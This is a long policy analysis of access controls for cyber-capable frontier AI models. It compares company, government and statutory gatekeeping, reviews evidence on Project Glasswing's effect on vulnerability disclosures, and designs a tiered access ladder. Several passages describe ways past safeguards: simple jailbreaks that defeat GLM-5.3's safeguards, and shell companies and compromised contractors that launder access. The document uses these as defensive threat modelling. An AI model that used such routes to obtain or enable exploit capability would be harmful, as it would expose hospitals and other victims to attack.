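OpenAI comes closest to arguing that companies should choose. In April it argued that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it later accepted the June preview as a short-term measure. The White House also endorses company choice in its public statements. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that on 1 October the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry.

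Speed and scale are the best arguments for this position. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in days, while BIS takes about two months to decide on an export licence. A government office that can vet 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol would need a very large staff to vet the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic hopes to reach. Companies can also see how customers use their models, and an applicant that one company wrongly rejects can try another.

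David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued in July that delay helps China. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released a model that had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. If foreign hackers can use a comparable model without approval, slow approvals in the US mostly hold back defenders.

AI providers have a financial interest in whom they trust. Anthropic and OpenAI often gave early access to major business customers, CNBC notes. These customers may be trustworthy, but early access also gives them a head start over their competitors. If a provider approves the wrong party, it doesn't pay for most of the damage, so it has less reason to be careful than potential victims, such as hospitals.

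### The case for letting the government choose

Governments have information that companies don't. A testing firm may pass both a passport check and a business register search even though an intelligence agency already knows it is a front. Governments are also responsible for public safety, and they can compel companies that refuse to cooperate. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would happen if the next AI developer did not come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

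The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. If the comparison holds, leaving access to a company would be like letting a uranium supplier decide which countries may have a bomb. That supports a government role in controlling access to the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The comparison is a poor guide to the lower tiers, because ordinary defenders, such as those protecting hospitals, need AI models for their daily work but don't need highly enriched uranium.

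The main danger is that officials could reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee an advanced model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. However, the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, so some observers suspected that the June order was also aimed at the company. Commerce could have addressed that suspicion by publishing its reasons for the order.

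### The case for a published law

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress goes further and asks Congress to require disclosure and court review of any restriction, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn one. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

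Published criteria would help honest applicants and make favouritism easier to detect. If the law required a trusted partner to defend critical infrastructure and meet certain security standards, a rejected utility could compare itself with accepted ones. A court or independent body could then ask officials to justify treating them differently.

Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Laws take time to pass and amend, while a new model can make a threshold obsolete within months. A judge may also struggle to assess a jailbreak, especially if the evidence is classified. These problems are reasons to leave technical thresholds to a regulator and to allow emergency action before a hearing, but they don't justify having no hearing afterwards. The US programme for dangerous germs already allows suspension first and an appeal afterwards.

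This is the strongest of the three positions because it can use the strengths of the other two. Companies could still handle routine applications, and intelligence agencies could still warn them about particular applicants. The law would mainly limit what either could do in secret. Some politics would remain, since Congress could write bad criteria and a president could appoint a partisan regulator.

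Congress had not passed such a law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would affect users most directly, because they could not get an advanced model until the government approved its release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might make developers more careful about whom they give access to.

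Whoever can block a release can also influence who gets access. The government had no formal power to approve GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still agreed to start with 20 customers. A regulator that could legally refuse a launch would have more influence over who got access first. A law on releases would therefore need to set out how officials may choose between customers, or the hospital could face the same secret list under a new authority.

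## Does restricted access help defenders, and who pays for it?

People left off the list of trusted organisations are at a disadvantage, whoever draws it up. The usual justification is that restricting access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. Project Glasswing, which gave a few large companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the best test of this so far, because the CVE catalogue records the flaws that companies disclose.

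*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines whether the Glasswing firms disclosed more flaws than they would have without the model, and what attackers did with those flaws. It uses 176,384 CVE entries from January 2024 to October 2026, along with 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database.

### Thirteen firms with the model and 267 without it

The firms with access are Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms have barred Chinese-owned firms since September 2025, so none of the 267 could join later. Mosk also tries adding Russian firms, which the terms bar too, but they account for only ten flaws in the period.

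A Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month before the launch and the average Chinese firm fewer than one, so Mosk compares growth rates instead of totals. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 20 flaws a month to 55, while a Chinese firm goes from 4 to 5. The estimated effect of access is then:

(55 / 20) / (5 / 4) − 1 = 1.2, or 120%

Mosk's main result is also an increase of about 120%, or roughly 36 extra disclosures per firm per month. The increase was not limited to trivial flaws. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that a stranger can exploit over a network, without a login or the victim's help, roughly doubled.

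The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. The table shows Mosk's main tests of this assumption, converted into percentages.

| Comparison | Period | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | October 2025 – September 2026 | 120% |
| Chinese firms, with more weight on firms that disclose many flaws | Same | 211% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for a separate growth trend at Glasswing firms | January 2024 – September 2026 | 99% |
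| Chinese firms, allowing for an earlier Anthropic model | October 2025 – September 2026 | 63% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | Same | 120% |
| 26 large firms outside China | October 2025 – May 2026 | 40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 | −3% |

The pretend launch in 2025 showed no effect, which is reassuring because any effect then would have come from something other than Mythos. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm also makes little difference to the results.

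The rise looks much smaller, at 40%, when measured against the 26 large firms outside China, such as Adobe and Intel. That comparison stops in May, before Anthropic added about 150 unnamed organisations. The shorter period probably explains most of the difference, because the gap with Chinese firms was also modest at first, at 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second. The 40% figure is too low if some of the 26 firms were among the other organisations that got the model at launch.

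The comparison with China has a different weakness. Chinese firms could not use any leading American model, so Glasswing firms may have found some of the flaws attributed to Mythos with other American models. The estimated effect of Mythos falls to 63% when Mosk allows for a separate effect starting in February, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That figure may be too low, since the launch partners were already using Mythos in March, but the test does not account for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April.

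Part of the rise in disclosures also did not come directly from Mythos. Disclosures at the average Glasswing firm rose by about 86 a month, before any comparison with other firms. About 28 of these additional disclosures came from the firm's own security team, whose monthly total rose from 4 to 32. This is the clearest sign that the model helped. Another 36 came from people outside the firm, and the rest have no recorded finder. Some of the outsiders may work for other Glasswing members, but independent researchers had access only to public models.

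Chinese law could distort the comparison too. Vendors in China must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the law restricts sharing them with foreigners. If officials had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk finds no sign of this. After the launch, Chinese vendors went from publishing 46 of their own flaws a month to 62, and independent researchers received credit for more flaws in Chinese products. But public data can't reveal any flaws that officials kept out of every database.

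Anthropic chose firms that make some of the world's most widely used software and have large security teams. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital or a water company would do with the same model.

### Why the share of exploited flaws fell but the number did not

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. But Mosk found no detectable change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the Glasswing firms with the 26 large firms outside China. The Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

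Both results can be true because the firms disclosed so many more flaws. If attackers exploit 2 of 100 disclosed flaws, the share exploited is 2%. If the firms disclose 300 and attackers still exploit 2, the share falls by two thirds, to 0.67%.

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. The added flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard system for predicting exploitation. Public exploit code also grew roughly in line with disclosures, at least when Mosk used the large firms outside China for comparison. It is therefore good news that Mosk found no evidence that attackers used the added flaws in the first three months.

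The claim that defenders found the flaws before attackers did needs stronger evidence. If Glasswing had made that happen, the number of zero-days (flaws that attackers are already exploiting when the vendor discloses them) should have fallen. The Glasswing firms had about four a month, and Mosk found no significant change in that number. Zero-days were bound to become a smaller share of disclosed flaws, because a flaw that a model finds by scanning code is rarely one that came to light through an attack.

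Mosk writes in the abstract that the model helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is accurate, but attackers might never have found those flaws. In the body of the paper, Mosk accepts that the data do not show that the fixes pre-empted attacks, and calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive. The comparison with China rests on only 8 Chinese flaws that attackers exploited within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. These counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. An effect on zero-days may also take longer to appear, since most of the zero-days used in the summer were probably developed before Glasswing began.

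The study measures the value of having the model, not the value of keeping it from others. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, both the thirteen firms and the extortionists would have had it, but nobody can observe what the extortionists would have done with it. The study also provides no evidence on moving parties between tiers according to their conduct, because Anthropic gave all thirteen firms early access and Mosk has no record of anyone earning or losing it through their behaviour.

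### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Other counts also show the surge. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, measured a 563% rise in disclosures for Google's Chrome browser. Neither count has a comparison group, and OpenAI was running a similar effort through Daybreak, so the counts can't show how much of the rise came from Glasswing.

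The partners' own figures are much larger than Mosk's estimate, which implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across thirteen firms. In May Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Most of the partners' findings were still unpublished in May, so outsiders could not check them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though independent tests put it well ahead at exploiting them.

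The best public record covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 6,202 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects as high- or critical-severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high- or critical-severity. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

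Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for preparing a fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public ledger after nearly five months, when it listed 202 fixed flaws, about 9% of those that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Among flaws with a second rating, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with prioritising flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic's records.

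Mosk found no such bottleneck. The time between an outside report and a vendor's fix did not increase at the Glasswing firms, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Security teams at Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also kept their median time to a fix at one day. But these measures cover only flaws that somebody has fixed and disclosed, so they would miss a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

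Staffing explains part of the difference. Microsoft can assign more engineers when many reports arrive, but an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them. A provider that gives one group a better tool for finding flaws should expect to pay some of another group's costs of fixing them.

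### Researchers who lost ground

Independent bug bounty researchers did not get access to Mythos, but those who studied Glasswing firms' code had to compete with security teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than one with no such history, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China.

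Most researchers find few flaws, so the 57% decline amounts to about one fewer flaw per researcher every two years among the 981 who had done most of their work on Glasswing code. The decline may have begun before the launch, since these researchers' output on Glasswing code was already slowly falling in 2025. The total number of flaws that outsiders reported to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mainly because of people who had received no credit in 2024.

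Mosk finds no sign that the established researchers gave up, and other firms gained from their attention. The study counts flaws, not payments, so it is unknown whether the researchers earned less. A researcher who moves from Google's code to a small company's may find more flaws but earn less if the small company pays no bounty.

Individuals are also at a disadvantage because even skilled freelancers can't join the upper tiers. The study can't measure the effect of this exclusion, since Mosk's data on researchers end in September, before Anthropic opened its tiers, and no public record shows what those freelancers would have found with access.

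### Firms in excluded countries

Chinese firms fell behind the Glasswing firms, though their combined disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193. They could use Chinese models, but the best of these were considerably weaker than Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working exploit, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

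Anthropic excluded these firms because of who owns them, without judging how any of them would have used the model. The restriction has a security rationale, since a firm could pass its findings to the Chinese state, and the law already requires it to report flaws in its own products. But the restriction also harms people outside China. Many of the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which criminals collect into large networks of infected devices that can attack a hospital in any country. A provider could reduce this harm without giving the manufacturers access, by having a trusted firm scan their products and report the flaws.

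### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can download a similar one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models by mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute warned that these figures did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which had made an unusually large jump.

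In July British and American officials published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about Moonshot's new open-weight model. The technology site The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The model also helped with cyberattacks without refusing.

In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

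Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 gets the same score on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may build the same kinds of exploit less reliably than Mythos Preview does. By Anthropic's account, the head start lasted about four months, but Barry's estimate would make it six or seven.

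That lead is short compared with the time a repair takes. Suppose a Glasswing firm found a flaw 30 days after getting the model and used the full 90 days to publish a fix. With a four-month lead, attackers would have a similar model on about the day users could first install the fix. With a seven-month lead, users would have about three months to install it before then. Large vendors may be faster. In Mosk's data, the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, though a vendor may reserve the number only when its fix is nearly ready.

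Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this cheaply for Firefox before users had received the update. A flaw that Mythos finds and Mozilla fixes therefore remains dangerous until the new version reaches people's computers. Mosk has no data on when users installed updates, so the study can't show how much safer users became.

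The head start was even shorter for organisations that joined late. Those admitted in June had two months less than the launch partners. Anthropic opened its three tiers in October, but GLM-5.3 had been public since August. A small hospital that joined in October got a newer Mythos model, but it had missed the period when only trusted defenders were supposed to have the first model's abilities.

Closed models keep improving, so a provider can renew the lead with each release. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a much better defended network in every completed run. Defenders with early access to such models can look for flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss. But each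 release also gives maintainers more flaws to fix quickly, while they are still fixing the ones found earlier.

The latest attacks suggest a limit to what early access can do. In early November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, so a hospital with an old, unpatched server is exposed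 however many new flaws Glasswing's members find, and it needs somebody to install the updates it already has.

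## How could labs and regulators build a ladder that is hard to launder through?

A head start of four to seven months protects few hospitals if an extortionist can use a shell company to reach the same model in the first week. Two published designs set out how to decide who gets which abilities. Both are much clearer about how to assign a party to a level than about how to move it up or down later.

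### Two published designs

The 2025 paper on differential access proposes three ways to give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers. Under Promote Access, a developer spreads low-risk abilities as widely as possible and may subsidise defenders who adopt them. Under Manage Access, it opens riskier abilities to defenders it has vetted. Under Deny by Default, it gives the most dangerous abilities to a few organisations, or runs the model itself and shares only the results.

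To choose between them, the developer rates the model's hacking skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area. The developer also rates each defender's maturity (how well it protects itself and whether it can put the tool to use) and its criticality (how much others depend on it). Apple rates highly on both. A water company may be critical but immature, while a skilled independent researcher may be mature but not critical.

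These ratings measure how much good a defender could do with access and how well it would protect that access, but not whether the defender is honest. The paper's criteria do include having no history of malicious behaviour, but a new shell company would meet that criterion because it has no history.

Toh and Jain, who sort AI systems before users, assess each system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. Each assessment points to one of three tiers, and the highest one wins:

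tier = the highest tier that any of the four assessments indicates

A developer therefore can't get a dangerous model into the open tier by calling it educational. But good model safeguards can't lower a system's tier either, so a public chatbot built on a frontier model would fall in Tier 3, which is for vetted organisations and purposes. Most people would then lose a service they now use with full model safeguards. That loss isn't justified when a provider can restrict the few dangerous abilities separately.

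| | Differential access | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | A defender can request more access for a justified task | A system that passes its safety tests gets the widest access its tier allows; no rule for users |
| Demotion | Revocation, or a temporary suspension while a committee reviews the case | Revocation, without rules on when or for how long |
| Return after demotion | Not set out | Not set out |
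| Resale | Licences and monitoring for products built on the model | Limits on redistribution in the higher tiers |
| Who runs it | The developer, perhaps with an outside body to vet users | National AI institutes or an international standards body |

Neither design explains what should happen when a member ignores a question, or whether a member's sister company can share its place.

### Rules for the example ladder

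The rules below would fill those gaps in the four-level example ladder. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has published evidence on which limits and deadlines work best.

| Level | Evidence for entry | Cap on harm | When the provider makes an inquiry | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Email address and payment | Little beyond what a downloadable model already does | The provider can restrict the account at once | No approval needed |
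| Identity verified | Identity document and live photograph | No working exploits | 14 days to answer | Two years |
| Organisation verified | Registration, owners, proof of testing work, each client's permission | Ten exploits before somebody reviews them, for listed systems only | 7 days to answer; exploits paused | One year |
| Specially approved | All of the above, plus individual review and authority over the critical system | One approved task, on computers the provider controls | All access paused until the member answers | Until the task ends, or six months at most |

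The cap is there because entry checks will fail. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* admits that the company's own checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Toh and Jain express a similar idea mathematically, as the widest access that keeps expected harm below a limit set by the regulator, but they don't explain how to measure that harm. At the third level, a provider could start by counting exploits:

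exploits obtained before a stop = exploits per day × (days until somebody notices + days until access stops)

Suppose a firm can request four exploits a day, an inspector notices a problem after three days, and the firm then has seven days to answer the provider's question. It could collect 4 × (3 + 7), or 40 exploits, by the deadline. If the provider pauses access to exploits when it sends the question, the total falls to 12, and lowering the limit to three a day cuts it to nine. The seven-day deadline is therefore safe only with the pause. Counting exploits is still crude, so an exploit for widely used software that few people have patched should use up the whole allowance.

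Approval should cover only one organisation and its named users; affiliates, customers and suppliers must apply separately. It should end when the organisation changes owners. Otherwise, an extortionist could buy a small approved testing firm instead of faking one. But if a provider bans a company for misuse, the ban should also cover the businesses that company controls.

A member that misses a deadline should drop one level automatically, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left dozens of checks open long after they were due. BIS allows two 60-day periods before it moves a party to its strictest list, but an exploit can do damage within hours, so AI providers need to set deadlines in days. The provider should record the reason for the demotion as "unresolved" and keep that category separate from "misuse", as nuclear inspectors and BIS both do.

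An unresolved member returns to its old level as soon as it answers and passes a check, because a long wait would give a member that is already late little reason to answer at all. A member that has misused the model stays out longer and must reapply.

Expiry makes spare accounts harder to keep, because a fraudster with ten shell companies has to produce ten recent client references every year. The differential-access paper adds a variation for the top level, where access can end as soon as the defender finishes the task that justified it.

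### An honest small firm

The five-person firm that tests hospitals' security reaches the second level within days, once its testers have shown their passports. To reach the third, it supplies its registration, two testers' certificates and a reference from a past client. The provider phones the hospital to confirm the next test. These checks delay the firm by perhaps a few weeks but don't keep it out.

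The firm should also expect questions from the provider later. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest users each month, as in the earlier example, there is a 45% chance that it will flag at least one of the five testers within a year. Suppose the provider asks about a flag on 23 December, when everyone at the firm is on holiday. The provider pauses the firm's access to exploits that day and demotes the firm on 30 December. On 4 January a tester sends the hospital's signed permission, and two days later the provider restores the firm's old level.

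The firm has lost two weeks of exploit work without doing anything wrong. A second contact person would reduce the risk, as would a question that identifies the request and lists the documents needed to settle it. The provider should not count the episode against the firm at renewal.

### A shell company

An extortionist can set up a fake testing firm by buying a dormant two-year-old company, which is old enough to satisfy the registration rule. The provider can catch the cheapest of these shell companies by checking the names on their certificates against the issuer's directory, which exposes forgeries, and by calling the public number of the hospital they claim as a client.

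A richer extortionist can hire two certified testers who believe the firm is real, then test a small clinic at a loss to earn a genuine reference. This firm would pass the entry rules, though only after spending months and two salaries. It can then ask for an exploit against the clinic's server and use it on a large hospital that runs the same software. The request is within the approved list, so inspectors may miss it too. Only the cap limits the damage. In the example, the firm gets at most nine exploits if an inspector notices within three days, and ten if nobody notices before the review.

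If the large hospital discovers the attack, investigators might match the exploit to the provider's records. The provider then asks the shell company to explain, pauses its access to exploits, and demotes it after a week without a reply. The extortionist could still use the same company to seek access from another provider.

### A trusted firm with a compromised contractor

Suppose the honest firm hires a contractor to help with a large test. Entry checks on the firm would not reveal a problem with the contractor, so the ladder requires the firm to name everyone who uses the model and to give them devices that the firm controls. A thief with only the contractor's password could not log in, because logging in also requires a security key.

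A thief who controls the contractor's laptop would get through. If the thief asks for an exploit against a system that isn't on the approved list, the provider blocks the request and asks the firm about it. An honest firm can answer within hours. The provider then suspends the contractor's access, and the rest of the firm keeps theirs. OpenAI's biology programme requires members to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The same rule would work here if a firm that reports promptly keeps its trust level. Otherwise the firm would have a reason to stay quiet.

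The ladder would probably not catch a contractor who makes only approved requests and sells the results. A limit on exploits would not have caught the forum members who used Mythos Preview to build simple websites, so the rules on named users and devices should also cover the provider's own suppliers.

### Should a demotion at one provider count at the others?

A shell company banned by one provider may be able to start again with another. Suppose each of three providers has a 30% chance of detecting any given misuse. On average, the company will have committed about 3.3 misuses by the time the first provider catches it, and 10 by the time all three have. If the first ban applied everywhere, the total would stay at about 3.3.

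But automatic sharing would also spread mistakes. Suppose each of three providers wrongly demotes 1% of its honest members a year, and the errors are independent. Without sharing, an honest firm that uses all three has a one in a million chance of losing every account in the same year. With sharing, any one mistake closes all three accounts, so the chance rises to 3%.

A better rule treats another provider's report as a reason to investigate. If the second and third providers run their own checks, which wrongly confirm the report for 5% of honest firms and catch 90% of malicious ones, the honest firm's risk of losing access to all three providers falls to about 1 in 13,000. The shell would average about four misuses instead of 3.3. This small loss of protection is worth accepting, but the figures hold only if each provider looks for its own evidence instead of copying the first one's conclusion.

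Companies mainly share information about threats. Six of them (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Members can exchange details of possible attackers and use them to improve their monitoring, but the nine permitted uses don't mention customers' bans or tier status. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and that the Forum plans a trial with other AI developers.

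Companies that agree to refuse the same customer may break competition law even if each could refuse it alone, and the customer might be a start-up that competes with them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an exemption for companies that exchange information to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". The proposed exemption copies one in a 2015 US law on sharing cybersecurity information. Its wording would probably protect a warning about an extortionist, but it's less clear that it would protect a joint decision to turn a customer away. That uncertainty is another reason to let each provider decide for itself.

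Sharing also exposes personal data, since a report shows that a named person used a service and came under suspicion. Anthropic leaves applicants' identity documents and selfies with Persona, which also checks identities for OpenAI. Persona could in principle recognise a banned person without either provider sending the other a passport. But Anthropic's contracts limit its partners to verification and fraud prevention, so the providers would first have to determine whether matching bans is a permitted use, and tell applicants about it.

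*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends precise limits on what participants share, enforceable handling rules, and strong security for the shared system. It also favours speed over completeness. Putting speed first is right when sharing an attacker's internet address, which a provider can block and later unblock with little harm, but wrong when sharing an accusation that could close a business.

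Whether a provider shares a demotion should therefore depend on the reason for it. Providers should enter confirmed misuse in a shared record, with the date, the type of evidence and any appeal. They should not share an unresolved inquiry unless it concerns the top level, and they should never share administrative demotions. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026), a user of OpenAI's forum says they lost cyber access because their paid plan had lapsed, then failed verification after buying a new one. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another user says OpenAI blamed the loss of access on a technical fault, then declared them ineligible. If these accounts are accurate, a shared list of all demotions would have presented billing problems and software faults to other providers as signs of danger.

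Somebody also has to keep the record. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies want to model a new standards body on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA already keeps such a record: when a broker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to file the reason, and the next employer has to check it. But FINRA works under a government agency, which hears appeals against its penalties. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the AI companies plan to launch their body by early 2027 without government oversight. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that even sharing information about distillation needs more explicit oversight. The case for oversight is stronger for a record that can shut a customer out of the whole market.

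### Reasons, appeals and missing credentials

An applicant can't correct a mistake without knowing what it was. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher says OpenAI rejected them repeatedly, although Anthropic had approved them instantly. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that verification "does not support retries or appeals". The researcher says a colleague on the same team passed after trying several devices. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the cause may have been technical.

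Anthropic gave general reasons for refusing access in its October guide. It considers what an organisation does, which tier it wants, and whether its identity can be confirmed. It also weighs local laws and the risk that access could be diverted or that somebody could force the organisation to hand it over. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A provider should tell a rejected firm which of these reasons applied, because the firm can replace a weak document but can't change its country's laws. The provider can still keep the signals that reveal a forgery secret.

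Aspen Digital argues that rules for early access should be as visible as companies' policies on reporting software flaws. Publishing results would help too. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned and how many appeals it has processed. Separate figures for each tier and country would show whether honest applicants from some places fail more often.

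An appeal needs a deadline and a reviewer who did not make the first decision. At the second and third levels, the provider could have ten working days to decide, after which an unresolved demotion would lapse unless it was for misuse. A demotion at the top level would stay in force while the appeal is unresolved, because one wrong restoration there could be catastrophic. If the provider rejects the appeal, the member could go to an independent body. The differential-access paper suggests outside vetting when a defender competes with the developer, and appeals raise the same conflict of interest.

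Some honest applicants have no recognised documents to submit. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper identity cards, for example, and a hospital's country may have no online company register or accredited testing firms. The ladder could offer such applicants other ways to prove the same facts:

- A national computer emergency response team could confirm that an organisation exists and does security work. It should not be the only route, because a government could refuse to vouch for its critics.
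- A tester without a certificate could take a supervised test on a practice network, with one machine declared off limits. This would show skill and an understanding of permission, though a fraudster can behave well while somebody watches.
- An established member could vouch for a few newcomers and lose that right if one of them misuses the model.

These applicants would start with a lower cap, perhaps two exploits before a review instead of ten. The provider may be right to refuse direct use where local law could force a firm to hand over its access, even if the firm is honest. The provider could still scan the firm's code and suggest fixes.

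### Dividing the work

Companies should handle inquiries and demotions as well as routine applications, because they hold the records. A regulator should set the cap for the top level and pass on warnings about fronts. It could also send fake applications to every provider and compare how many get through, since no company can test its rivals this way.

| Rule | Who should run it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
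| Evidence for entry | Companies, with warnings from the regulator | Borrowed from Anthropic's programme |
| Cap on harm | The regulator for the top level, companies below it | Untested |
| No inherited approval | Companies | Borrowed from Anthropic's programme |
| Deadline for answers | Companies | Borrowed from BIS, with much shorter periods |
| Automatic demotion | Companies | Untested |
| Return after a successful check | Companies | Supported by evidence from one experiment with students |
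| Expiry without renewal | Companies | Borrowed from the US programme for dangerous germs |
| Shared record of misuse | An independent body that the regulator supervises | Borrowed from US stockbroking; untested for AI |
| Reasons and appeal | Companies first, then the independent body | Borrowed from the US programme for dangerous germs; the provider's deadline is untested |
| Routes without recognised credentials | Companies, with national response teams | Untested |
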